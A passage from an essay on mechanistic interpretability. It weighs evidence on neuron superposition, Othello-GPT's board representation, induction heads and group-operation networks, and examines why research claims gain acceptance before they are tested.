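| Predict strong activations token by token, and put the predictions in place of the ablated neuron | 73% of the recoverable damage repaired | A description that lists several jobs |
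| Write new text that activates the neuron | Stronger activation than anything in 10 billion tokens | A description of one job out of several |

The first test has the same weakness as the holiday photographs, since the description "boats" would pass it even if neuron 417 responded to open water. The other two tests are harder to pass by luck. If an agent can write a text that activates the neuron more strongly than anything in a huge collection, the description applies to cases nobody used to write it. But an agent could do this for a neuron with three unrelated jobs by getting just one of them right. The description tests are therefore good evidence that people can predict what neurons respond to, but weaker evidence that each neuron has only one job.

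### A check on 23 models

The sparsity test used a single model. Eighteen days later, inneratom-ai (2026), working outside Goodfire, published *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that every neuron runs on every token.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed for each token still rose:

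| Dense family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

A person who spent one second on each of the 286,000 neurons would need more than three days to read through a single token. That number of neurons would make a whole model hard to understand even if every neuron were perfectly clear, so it is not evidence that the neurons are unclear. A test of sparsity cannot fully support the claim in the post's title.

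The check also makes the 92.2% look less general. Goodfire had left alone a shared expert that runs on every token. Counting that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, according to inneratom-ai. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the necessary share to 12%, still well below the 21.5% in the largest Gemma. The difference matters for the 90% figure because Qwen3-32B is a dense model. If dense models depend on more of their weaker activations, a label based on the strongest ones leaves out more of what the model uses.

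The router may also make neurons in experts look more selective than they are. If it sends only certain kinds of token to an expert, the neurons there will seem selective because they receive no others. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Nobody has yet run this check on Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on what the token is.

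### The same neuron, read from its output

Whether a neuron seems to do one job also depends on whether a researcher looks at its inputs or its output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires in texts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in texts about the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who sorted its inputs by topic would call it polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap examined its output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) and found that it pushes the model towards the word "John" in both cases. An automated description of what activates this neuron did not mention John.

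Looking at neurons' outputs gives a sharper test of superposition. Whenever a neuron fires, it adds the same vector to the model's running calculation, scaled by its activation. A neuron that served both cats and cars would therefore push towards both each time, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted concept. Shone and Dunlap, working in an Anthropic fellowship programme, found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is the best support for Cammarata from outside Goodfire, but it depends on the tool that translates vectors into words and on a judgment about which words are unrelated.

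*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* also tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons chosen without labelled examples usually detected harmful text better than keyword search, but less well than classifiers trained on such examples. Neurons also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The detection result resembles what DeepMind found for sparse autoencoders, except that neurons need no extra training.

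### Where superposition may still be

Readable neurons would not rule out superposition elsewhere in a model. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) suggests that it occurs in the residual stream rather than among the neurons. The residual stream is the list of numbers that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. In Llama 3.1 8B, it has only 4,096 numbers, or dimensions. The model has 458,752 neurons, or 112 per dimension, so the vectors they add to the stream have to overlap. The number of neurons is a property of the model, unlike the size of an autoencoder's dictionary, which researchers choose. Even so, the overlap shows superposition only if the neurons carry many separate features.

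Linsefors, who has worked on toy models of computation in superposition, limits her claim to well-trained models near their full capacity. She gives four reasons for the claim. The first three are arguments about efficiency: overlap at every stage would cause too much noise, compression is needed more in the residual stream, and correcting the errors would probably use more resources than the overlap saved. A model would have to repeatedly clean up false readings like those in the pentagon of five features. The fourth is that VPD, a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into parts, found fewer active parts in the neuron layers than there were neurons. This measurement is reliable only to the extent that VPD finds every part.

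Her proposal also offers another reading of Cammarata's architecture experiment. ConvNeXt, one of the modern designs that Leiphone mentions, has a residual stream, while the original InceptionV1 does not. The better architecture may have only moved the overlap between features out of the neurons rather than removing it from the network. Researchers could test this by improving the architecture without adding a residual stream and checking whether the last layer is still clean.

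### Tests still to run

Most of the evidence so far comes from ordinary inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts Goodfire had used and proposed harder ones: gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and sequences whose pattern the model can learn only from the prompt itself. People hope to use interpretability to predict how a model will behave in untested situations, so a neuron that means "Colorado" in news articles but something else in a jailbreak would be a serious problem. The post also suggests judging an explanation by whether it tells people more about what the model will do than they could learn by reading the prompt.

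People who did not propose the 90% figure still need to test it, and inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to do so. The result will depend on choices the labellers can make before they see any neurons: how weak an activation to include, whether to score poles or whole neurons, and whether to count "John" as one job or two.

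## Which informal conjectures held up when tested?

Some interpretability conjectures have held up when tested, and others have held up only in part. In 2023 Neel Nanda proposed an explanation of how a network trained on the board game Othello represents the board, and experiments supported it. Induction heads, which are components of language models, turned out to matter less for learning from examples than many researchers had believed. Two teams that disagreed about how small networks combine permutations were each partly right. These three cases cannot show how often conjectures succeed, but they show what made some easier to test than others.

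### A board inside a network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of squares, such as "F4", and never the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction for the next move was legal 99.99% of the time. A version trained without any games that began on C5, one of the four possible openings, did almost as well, which shows that the model had not simply memorised games.

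Li and colleagues used probes to check whether the network kept track of the board. Each probe predicted from the activations whether a given square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the activations, were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than 26.7% on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer of neurons reduced the error to 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the untrained network.

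A powerful probe might compute the board from a record of the moves, so the team tested whether the network used the board information the probe had found. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one disc changed, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the new board. The network then averaged 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The average was just as low for boards that no legal game could produce.

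Li and colleagues concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". This was a problem for interpretability researchers because many of their methods look for features as directions in the activations. Nanda (2023) reports in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that Chris Olah had predicted that the probe was doing its own calculation on top of simpler, linear features. Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the representation really was nonlinear.

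### "Mine" and "theirs"

While looking at individual neurons, Nanda found one that seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when one player was to move, and to the opposite colours when the other was. This led him to propose that the network records each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. The same network predicts moves for both sides, so this way it doesn't have to learn the rules separately for each colour.

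The proposal also explains why the linear probes failed. Suppose the activation along one direction is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and the activation along another is +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is.

| Disc | Player to move | "Mine" reading | "Black to move" reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 |
| White | Black | −1 | +1 |
| White | White | +1 | −1 |

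Whatever weights a linear probe gives the two readings, the black rows cancel out and so do the white rows, so the probe's average score is the same for both colours and it can't separate them. It can still recognise empty squares. About 47% of squares in the test data were occupied, so a probe that found every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be wrong about 24% of the time, close to the error rate Li's team measured.

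If Nanda was right, a linear probe trained only on black's turns should work well on those turns and give the opposite colours on white's. If the network had stored "black" as a direction, the probe should have worked on both, and if the representation had been essentially nonlinear, it should have failed even on black's turns. Nanda reports near-perfect accuracy on black's turns and reasonably good accuracy on white's once he flipped the probe's answers. When he reversed the activations along a single direction to change a disc's owner, the network predicted moves that were legal on the new board. He called this editing experiment the weakest part of his work because he had tried only a few cases and the edits needed some tuning.

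Wattenberg, who had reportedly expected the opposite, later wrote a workshop paper with Nanda on the linear representation, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023). *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reported that linear edits at some layers, particularly about halfway through the network, changed the predicted moves.

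### How good is the "world model"?

Researchers often describe Othello-GPT as having a "world model", meaning an internal model of the process that produces its data. The probes and edits show that the network has a fairly accurate record of the board and uses it, but not that it has learned the rules in a general form.

The neuron that led Nanda to his proposal seems to respond when D1 has an opponent's disc, E2 has one of the player's own and C0 is empty (he numbers rows from zero). Those squares are in a diagonal line, so the neuron detects one way C0 can be a legal move. A network could predict legal moves with many such local checks and no general rule about trapping discs. Li's results on impossible boards don't rule this out, because a check on three squares works regardless of how the rest of the board came about. A better test would use moves that are legal only because of a long,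 rare line of discs, where a collection of local checks is more likely to have gaps.

The network's record of the board is also imperfect. Li and colleagues found that moderately sized probes were less accurate on squares that had just changed and on squares that had not changed for a long time. In a second network, trained on championship games, even the best probe was wrong on 9.4% of squares, and 5% of the network's top predictions were illegal. Training on expert play might make it less useful to track every disc, but this network also trained on only about 112,000 games, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes.

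Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the work with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral. They found similar board features in all of them, with accuracies of up to 99%, and called this much stronger evidence for a world model. The result is good evidence that the board representation is not specific to one network, but it doesn't rule out that all seven could represent the board accurately and still choose moves by local checks.

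### How an induction head works

In each layer of a transformer, several attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic found pairs of heads in small models that work together to continue a repeated pattern. Take the sequence "red boat blue kite red". The first head marks each token with the one before it:

| Token | Mark added by the first head |
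|---|---|
| red | none |
| boat | follows "red" |
| blue | follows "boat" |
| kite | follows "blue" |
| red | follows "kite" |

At the final "red", the second head, called the induction head, attends to the token marked as following "red". That token is "boat", so the head makes "boat" more likely as the next token. An induction head needs the first head's marks, so an ordinary model must have at least two layers to form one. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs the model has never seen together, but it can also lead to wrong predictions. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice and then by "Potter", and models became worse at predicting "Potter" there once they had induction heads.

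In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, even in large models. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text in a prompt to better predict later text. They measured it by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. Early in training, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models had neither the heads nor the jump.

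The formation of induction heads and the jump in in-context learning might have had a common cause, such as the model learning to combine its layers. To test this, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a head could see each token together with the one before it, which allows a single layer to do induction. They reasoned that if induction heads caused the jump, it should now appear in one-layer models and might come earlier in deeper ones, and both happened. They also ablated induction heads in small models, which removed much of the in-context learning.

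### What happened to the grades

Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence separately for small and large models:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models with attention only | Small models that also have neuron layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

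"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" included no ablations for its full-scale models and described its case as "preliminary and indirect evidence". It is clearer about which parts are uncertain than most papers on a new idea.

Some later papers kept part of this caution. A survey, *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), describes induction heads as "assumed critical" for in-context learning and calls for more ablations. But Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, say the field widely considered induction heads the main cause of in-context learning, and they set out to challenge that view. Their summary of the 2022 paper also drops its hedges. They say Olsson's team studied induction heads "as the mechanism behind" in-context learning, and that the initial evidence came from attention-only models with one to three layers.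 They don't mention that Olsson's team also examined large models and graded the evidence from them lower.

The meaning of "in-context learning" also shifted. Most researchers use it for few-shot learning, in which the prompt gives a few worked examples of a task and the model does the next one. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that this sense got more attention and explained why they measured the difference in loss instead. They also assumed that the two measures were correlated on average.

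### Induction heads against function vector heads

By 2025 there was a specific rival explanation, based on attention heads that two other teams had found. The output of these heads carries a compact summary of a task, called a function vector. For example, a researcher can record a head's average output on prompts that list pairs of opposites, such as "hot" and "cold", and insert it into a prompt where the answers are shuffled. If the model then becomes more likely to give the opposite of a new word, the head is a function vector head.

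Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They ablated up to a fifth of the heads in each model and tested few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten worked examples in each prompt. At first, removing either kind lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, and removing function vector heads lowered it most. But heads that scored high on one measure also tended to score high on the other, so the researchers then removed induction heads while keeping the top 2% of function vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still lowered it a lot.

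This is strong evidence against the popular version of the claim, that large models rely mainly on induction heads for few-shot learning, but weaker evidence against what Olsson's team had proposed. On their measure, the difference in loss between early and late tokens, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. The assumption that this measure and few-shot performance go together turned out to be wrong.

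The two kinds of head were also not completely separate. In most models, the typical function vector head ranked at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. So some of the function vector heads that the researchers removed may have done some induction, even though they protected the top 2% of induction heads.

Induction heads may also matter more during training than afterwards. In the Pythia models, they appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time. Function vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many of them had started out as induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt found none that changed in the other direction. They speculate that induction helps a model learn the more complex function vector mechanism. Researchers could test this by preventing induction heads from forming and checking whether function vector heads still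 appear.

### Two explanations of the same network

The third case began with a conversation at a party, according to Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) in *A Toy Model of Universality*. They trained small networks to combine the elements of a mathematical group. For example, the ways of rearranging a few cards form a group, because doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as some single rearrangement. Given two rearrangements, the network has to output that single one. Their main example used five objects, which have 120 rearrangements, but three cards, which have six, are enough to explain the dispute.

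Chughtai and colleagues argued that the network does the task by multiplying matrices. Put the three cards at the corners of a triangle. Moving every card on by one place is then a turn of 120 degrees, and swapping two cards is a flip. A small matrix can describe each of these movements, and multiplying two matrices gives the combined movement. To choose an answer, the network would in effect undo each candidate after the combined movement and score whatever movement is left, by adding up the numbers on its matrix's diagonal. If both inputs are turns of 120 degrees, the scores are:

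| Candidate | Movement left after undoing it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Turn of 240 degrees | None | 2 |
| Turn of 120 degrees | Turn of 120 degrees | −1 |
| No movement | Turn of 240 degrees | −1 |
| Any of the three swaps | A flip | 0 |

The correct answer always gets the highest score, because only the correct answer undoes the movement completely.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network and found a different mechanism. In their account, neurons sort the rearrangements into sets called cosets. One coset contains every rearrangement that sends the card in place 1 to place 3. If the first rearrangement moves that card to place *p*, and the second moves the card in place *q* to place 3, the combined rearrangement belongs to the coset exactly when *p* = *q*. One neuron can compute max(0, *q* − *p*) and another max(0,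 *p* − *q*). If either is above zero, the network can rule out every answer in the coset. With two turns of 120 degrees, *p* and *q* are both 2, so both neurons output zero and the coset is not ruled out. Similar neurons for the other starting and finishing places rule out the remaining wrong answers.

Both teams had substantial evidence. Chughtai and colleagues explained 85% of the variation in their main network's output scores with just two of the patterns their theory allowed. When they removed the part of the neurons' activity that matched the larger matrix product, the loss rose from almost nothing to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 from guessing evenly among 120 answers. Stander and colleagues replied that most of this evidence would look the same if the network used cosets, and that they found no sign of matrix multiplication except in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number.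 In more than 200 networks, over 99% of the neurons had responses that clustered by coset.

Stander's team also tested a change that made sense under their own explanation. Each neuron sets negative values to zero, so it takes two neurons to detect every case where *p* and *q* differ. One neuron could do this alone if it output the absolute value instead. When the team made this change in trained networks without retraining them, the loss went down. The matrix explanation did not predict this improvement or rule it out, since Chughtai's team had not said exactly how the neurons carried out the multiplication.

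### What later work decided

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams had described real properties of the neurons but had not worked out how the neurons combine to give the answer. The three-card example shows how the two accounts can fit together. Every turn or flip of the triangle moves its corners onto each other, so the matrices permute a small set of points. The turns and flips that send one corner to a given position form a coset. Wu's team found similar sets of points in the networks' weights. In the five-object networks, the most common pattern had five points.

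Each explanation was then tested by using it to write a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a given network. Trying every pair of inputs gives the exact accuracy but takes a long time. A good explanation should allow a faster method, in which the program checks a simplified network and then calculates a limit on how far the real one can differ from it. If the explanation leaves out too much, that limit is too loose to guarantee anything.

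On 100 networks trained with five objects, the program based on cosets guaranteed an accuracy of 0% every time, although the networks were perfectly accurate. The program based on the combined explanation guaranteed 50.4% on average and took about a third as long as trying every pair. Its guarantee was close to 100% for about half the networks and zero for the rest. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks, and in many of the others they could identify where the weights departed from their explanation.

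A guarantee of 0% does not refute the coset explanation, since a better program might derive a higher guarantee from it. But Wu's team also repeated Stander's interventions on a network that could not have been using cosets in the proposed way, and the results went in the same direction, so those interventions were weaker evidence for the coset explanation than they had seemed.

The combined explanation also accounted for why networks learned one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another of the same size, which had puzzled Chughtai's team. Wu's team found that the smallest set of points has five members for the first set of matrices and ten for the second. A complete circuit needs a neuron for each pair of points, so the first takes 25 neurons and the second takes 100.

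Later papers describe the outcome differently. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, write that Stander's work refuted the claim that networks generally use the matrix method. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, call the two original studies partly correct but "incomparable due to their experimental methodology". "Incomparable" is a poor description, because Stander's and Wu's teams both report using the same task and architecture as Chughtai's, and the teams disagreed about what their results meant.

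One part of Chughtai's account has since gained mathematical support. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training drives each neuron towards just one of the basic matrix patterns. The proof covers networks that square each neuron's input, whereas the disputed networks set negative values to zero, so it does not settle how the disputed networks work.

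### What made these claims testable

| | Othello board | Induction heads | Group operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction before the result | Olah expected linear features | One-layer models would show the jump after a change of design | Changes to the network would help or harm it in specific ways |
| Known answer to compare with | The position on the board | None | The mathematics of the group |
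| Size of system | Eight layers | Up to large language models | One hidden layer |
| Named rival | Linear or nonlinear, from the start | Function vector heads, found later | Matrices or cosets, within ten months |

Having a specific rival explanation to test seems to have mattered most. Li's team reported that linear probes had failed, which gave Nanda a definite result to explain and an opposing view to test. Olsson's team did consider other explanations, but "something else that forms at the same time" was too vague to show which heads to ablate. Nearly three years passed before Yin and Steinhardt published their comparison with function vector heads, which they could not have designed until someone had found those heads.

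Knowing the right answer was of limited help in testing explanations of how a network reached it. Nanda could check his probe against the true board, but the mathematics of a group only determines which answer is correct. Two teams using the same mathematics to study the same kind of network still disagreed about how it worked.

The tests took little time or compute because the systems were small. Nanda got his main results in about 20 hours, using weights and code that Li's team had released, and Stander's team could train more than 200 networks. But results from small systems may not carry over to larger ones. Induction heads and function vector heads differed in their effects on few-shot accuracy in the larger models that Yin and Steinhardt tested, but had similar effects in the smallest.

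## Why does acceptance run ahead of testing?

The resources needed for testing explain only part of the delay, since some late tests, such as training a second sparse autoencoder from a different seed, required few. Other proposed causes are vague terms, vivid examples, tools that assume the claim is true, small groups of researchers who cite each other, rewards for new results, and the lack of a score that would expose a bad explanation. Researchers have measured some of these in medicine and psychology. The evidence from machine learning is mostly case histories, which can show that a cause was present but seldom that it produced the delay.

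### Vague terms and vivid examples

A vague claim is hard to test because nobody can say which result would contradict it. Researchers took much longer to directly test internal covariate shift, which Lipton and Steinhardt later called speculation, than to test Tishby's information bottleneck theory, which was stated more precisely. But Tishby's theory also got much more publicity, so these two cases cannot show how much the precise wording mattered.

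In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis (2005) argued that a finding is less likely to be true in fields where researchers have more freedom in their definitions, outcomes and methods of analysis. He was writing about statistical findings outside machine learning, but interpretability researchers have the same freedom. For example, they can decide what counts as a neuron's "one main job" after seeing what the neuron responds to.

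Vivid examples may also make a claim more convincing than its evidence warrants. Neuron 4e:55, which responds to cat faces and car fronts, was a standard illustration of polysemantic neurons for six years before Cammarata looked at it again. Bolukbasi and colleagues saw coherent patterns even for random directions, which suggests that such examples are easy to find.

Nanda's explanation of Othello-GPT began with one striking neuron, but it held up. He used the neuron to derive a testable prediction about linear probes. Finding out whether vivid examples speed up acceptance would require comparing claims that had one with claims that did not.

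### How citations turned a hypothesis into a fact

The most detailed evidence on citation comes from medicine. Inclusion body myositis is a disease that damages muscles. Many researchers believed that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, found 242 English-language papers in PubMed that addressed this belief, and 675 citations between them that concerned it.

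Four papers from one laboratory reported the protein in patients' muscle fibres. Six others contained data that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of the six came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the rest, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these data, or about 50 each, while the six critical papers received about two each. No later paper disputed the critical data, and most left them out. The laboratory behind the four supportive papers had also written two of the critical ones, so the neglect depended on a paper's findings rather than its authorship.

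The claim spread mainly through papers with no data of their own. Greenberg traced every chain of citations through the network, and 95% of them passed through four review articles by a single research group. Some statements also became more certain as they were cited. Early papers hypothesized that the protein builds up before other damage appears, and later papers cited them but stated this as fact. Nine of the 37 citations on this point were to papers that did not mention it. On Latour and Woolgar's scale, the claim moved from type 1 or 2 to type 4 through citation alone. Greenberg also obtained nine funded grant proposals that relied on the claim, and found biased or invented support in eight of them.

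Greenberg studied one claim, which he chose himself, and ran no experiments to test it. Citation studies of other topics suggest that the bias is common but often smaller. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A* found that papers reporting harm from the chemical, which is used in plastics, were 1.5 times more likely to be cited than those reporting none. *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water and childhood asthma* found that five of the six most cited researchers worked in the same group. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, a review of surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs, describes 51 studies whose authors cited each other heavily but only twice cited a paper that questioned the operation.

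The evidence from machine learning consists of a few sentences, such as the one that called internal covariate shift "well-known" three months after its publication. Greenberg's method would also work for a claim like superposition, but someone would have to read each sentence that cites the claim and check whether the cited paper contains an experiment that supports it.

### Tools that assume the claim

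Greenberg also found that research tools can make a claim look better supported than it is. Some researchers had engineered mice and cells to overproduce β amyloid or the protein it comes from, on the grounds that patients' muscles did the same. In 17 papers on these models, 31 of the 32 citations to patient data went to the four papers that supported this claim. Some papers on the models then became leading authorities for the claim, although they contained no data on patients' muscles.

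Sparse autoencoders have played a similar role for superposition. Bricken and colleagues assumed superposition was likely when they chose the size of their dictionaries, and *Representational Capacity* later treated the output of such dictionaries as evidence for it.

But tools also make some tests easier. Korznikov and colleagues could compare ordinary dictionaries with random ones because a standard method and standard scores already existed.

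### Why groups can settle too early

People can reach a false consensus even when everyone reasons well. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman (2025) explains this with a bag that contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns drawing three marbles in private and then announce which colour they think is more common. Suppose the first three people say "red" and the fourth draws two blue and one red. The fourth person can infer that the first drew at least two red marbles. Their two draws together therefore contain either three of each colour or four red and two blue, so the fourth person also says "red". Later people reason in the same way, and their announcements reveal little about what they drew. Economists call this an information cascade. In laboratory versions, groups also failed to use everything their members knew, although some people broke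 the chain by trusting their own draw.

The belief that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF may have spread like this, since most of the people janus talked to may have had no independent information about its training. A wish to agree can make the problem worse. In the simulations from *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), conformity alone could lead a group to a stable false belief.

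Sharing actual data can also mislead a group, a result known as the Zollman effect. Suppose ten doctors have an old drug that works for 50% of patients and a new one that works for 50.1%. They know the old drug's success rate but think the new one's could be 50.1% or 49.9%. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients the drug she thinks is better, then updates her belief using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with. If all ten go back to the old drug, nobody collects more data on the new one, so the mistake becomes permanent.

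When every doctor sees all the results, one unlucky run of results can make them all give up on the new drug at once. If the doctors are in a ring and each sees only her two neighbours' results, discouraging results spread slowly, and someone further round the ring may keep using the new drug long enough to show that it works. In simulations published in 2007, Zollman found that closely connected groups agreed faster but were more often wrong. He reported that this held however much the two options differed.

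*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations with a wider range of settings and found that the effect mostly disappeared. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients each, raising the new drug's success rate to 51% cut the ring's advantage to less than two percentage points, and raising it to 52.5% or more eliminated the advantage. Larger groups also gained little from the ring. With 100 doctors and the original success rates, fully connected groups reached the right answer 99.1% of the time and rings 100%, but the rings took an average of 1,977 rounds instead of 20.

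The effect therefore appears in the model only when the options are hard to tell apart and the group has little data. Zollman now says in his own review that the value of keeping a variety of opinions depends on how hard the problem is. He also cites experiments in which groups searching for good solutions sometimes did better when their members saw less of each other's work. Rosenstock and colleagues point out better remedies than hiding good data, such as having some researchers keep investigating the less popular option. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo also conclude in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks* (2025) that reducing contact is only one way to stop a group from settling too early.

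More contact can help, depending on what people share. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates a dispute between an older theory, that a burning solid releases a substance called phlogiston and so loses mass, and a newer one, that it takes up oxygen and so gains mass. Eight simulated scientists saw only how much gas burning used up, and eight saw only the change in mass. When the two groups shared what they expected to observe under each theory, the first group favoured phlogiston and the second favoured oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen.

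These models apply only loosely to interpretability. The Zollman effect requires rival explanations to be very hard to tell apart, and rival explanations of a neuron can be. But in the drug model, every patient who takes the new drug provides some useful information. Researchers who keep showing neuron 417 holiday photographs learn almost nothing about whether it detects boats or water, however many colleagues they have. And when NLP and mechanistic interpretability researchers worked apart, known criticisms of probing did not reach the people who needed them.

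### Negative results that nobody sees

Journals and researchers tend to favour positive results. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* describes a 1959 survey of four journals in which 97% of the articles that used significance tests supported their authors' hypotheses. A similar survey of psychology and psychiatry papers in 2010 found that more than 92% did. These figures do not show how many negative results went unpublished, since researchers might simply be good at choosing hypotheses. Drug trials are better evidence because companies have to register them with the US regulator. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson et al., 2016) cites a review of 74 registered antidepressant studies. Journals published 37 of the 38 positive studies as positive. They published only three of the 24 negative studies as negative, and another five in a form that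 made them look positive.

Nissen and colleagues built a mathematical model of how selective publication affects belief. Suppose the claim that neuron 417 detects boats has a 30% chance of being true before anyone tests it. Each test comes out positive 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Researchers publish every positive result but only one in ten negative ones.

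| For every 100 tests | Claim is true | Claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Positive results, all published | 80 | 20 |
| Negative results | 20 | 80 |
| Negative results published | 2 | 8 |
| Positive share of published results | 97.6% | 71.4% |

Most published results are therefore positive even if the claim is false. Now suppose that four positive results and one negative result have appeared. A reader who ignores the filter starts with odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. She multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4 for each positive result and divides them by 4 for the negative one:

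0.43 × 4⁴ ÷ 4 ≈ 27

Odds of 27 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 96%, so she would probably regard the claim as established.

A reader who allows for the filter uses the last row of the table instead. Each positive result multiplies her odds by only 0.976/0.714, or 1.37, because positive results would dominate either way. The negative result multiplies them by 0.024/0.286, or 0.085:

0.43 × 1.37⁴ × 0.085 ≈ 0.13

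That is a probability of about 11%, lower than the 30% she started with. The four successes alone would have raised her belief to about 60%, but for her the one published failure outweighs them.

Running more tests may not help the first reader. If the claim is false, 100 more tests add 20 positive results and eight negative ones to the literature, so on average she becomes more confident in it. Researchers would have to publish more than a quarter of their negative results before new papers tended to make her less confident. Nissen and colleagues found similar thresholds for other error rates. When researchers published too few negative results, asking for stronger evidence before accepting a claim did little good and sometimes made things worse. True claims, however, nearly always became accepted.

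In the model, readers know how often tests go wrong, but in interpretability they rarely do. A neuron that responds only to water would pass the holiday photograph test almost every time, so there would be hardly any negative results to publish. Nissen and colleagues modelled a milder case, in which tests wrongly support a false claim 25% of the time but readers believe the rate is 5%. Some false claims then became accepted even when researchers published everything. In interpretability, weak tests may therefore do more harm than unpublished results. Nobody can say how many results go unpublished, because the field has no register like the one for drug trials.

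Negative results may become easier to publish once a claim is famous, because they are then surprising. In evolutionary biology, the first papers on whether animals prefer symmetrical mates all reported strong effects, and negative findings appeared more often as the idea became established. When Nissen and colleagues added this pattern to their model, fewer false claims became accepted. The pattern could also help explain why acceptance so often comes before testing in machine learning. By 2018, thousands of people had read the internal covariate shift explanation, so a paper contradicting it was probably more surprising than it would have been in 2015, when the conjecture was new.

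### No score for explanations

Zach Furman argued in a 2025 forum post that interpretability researchers who act on weak evidence can fool themselves for much longer than others in machine learning, because no benchmark measures whether they have understood a network. Someone with a new idea for an image classifier can try it on weak evidence, because its accuracy on a public benchmark such as ImageNet will soon show whether it works, and people drop ideas that score badly. Furman thought the lack of such a test explained why saliency maps, the study of single neurons and sparse autoencoders had each attracted so much enthusiasm and then stalled, though he added that autoencoders might still prove useful.

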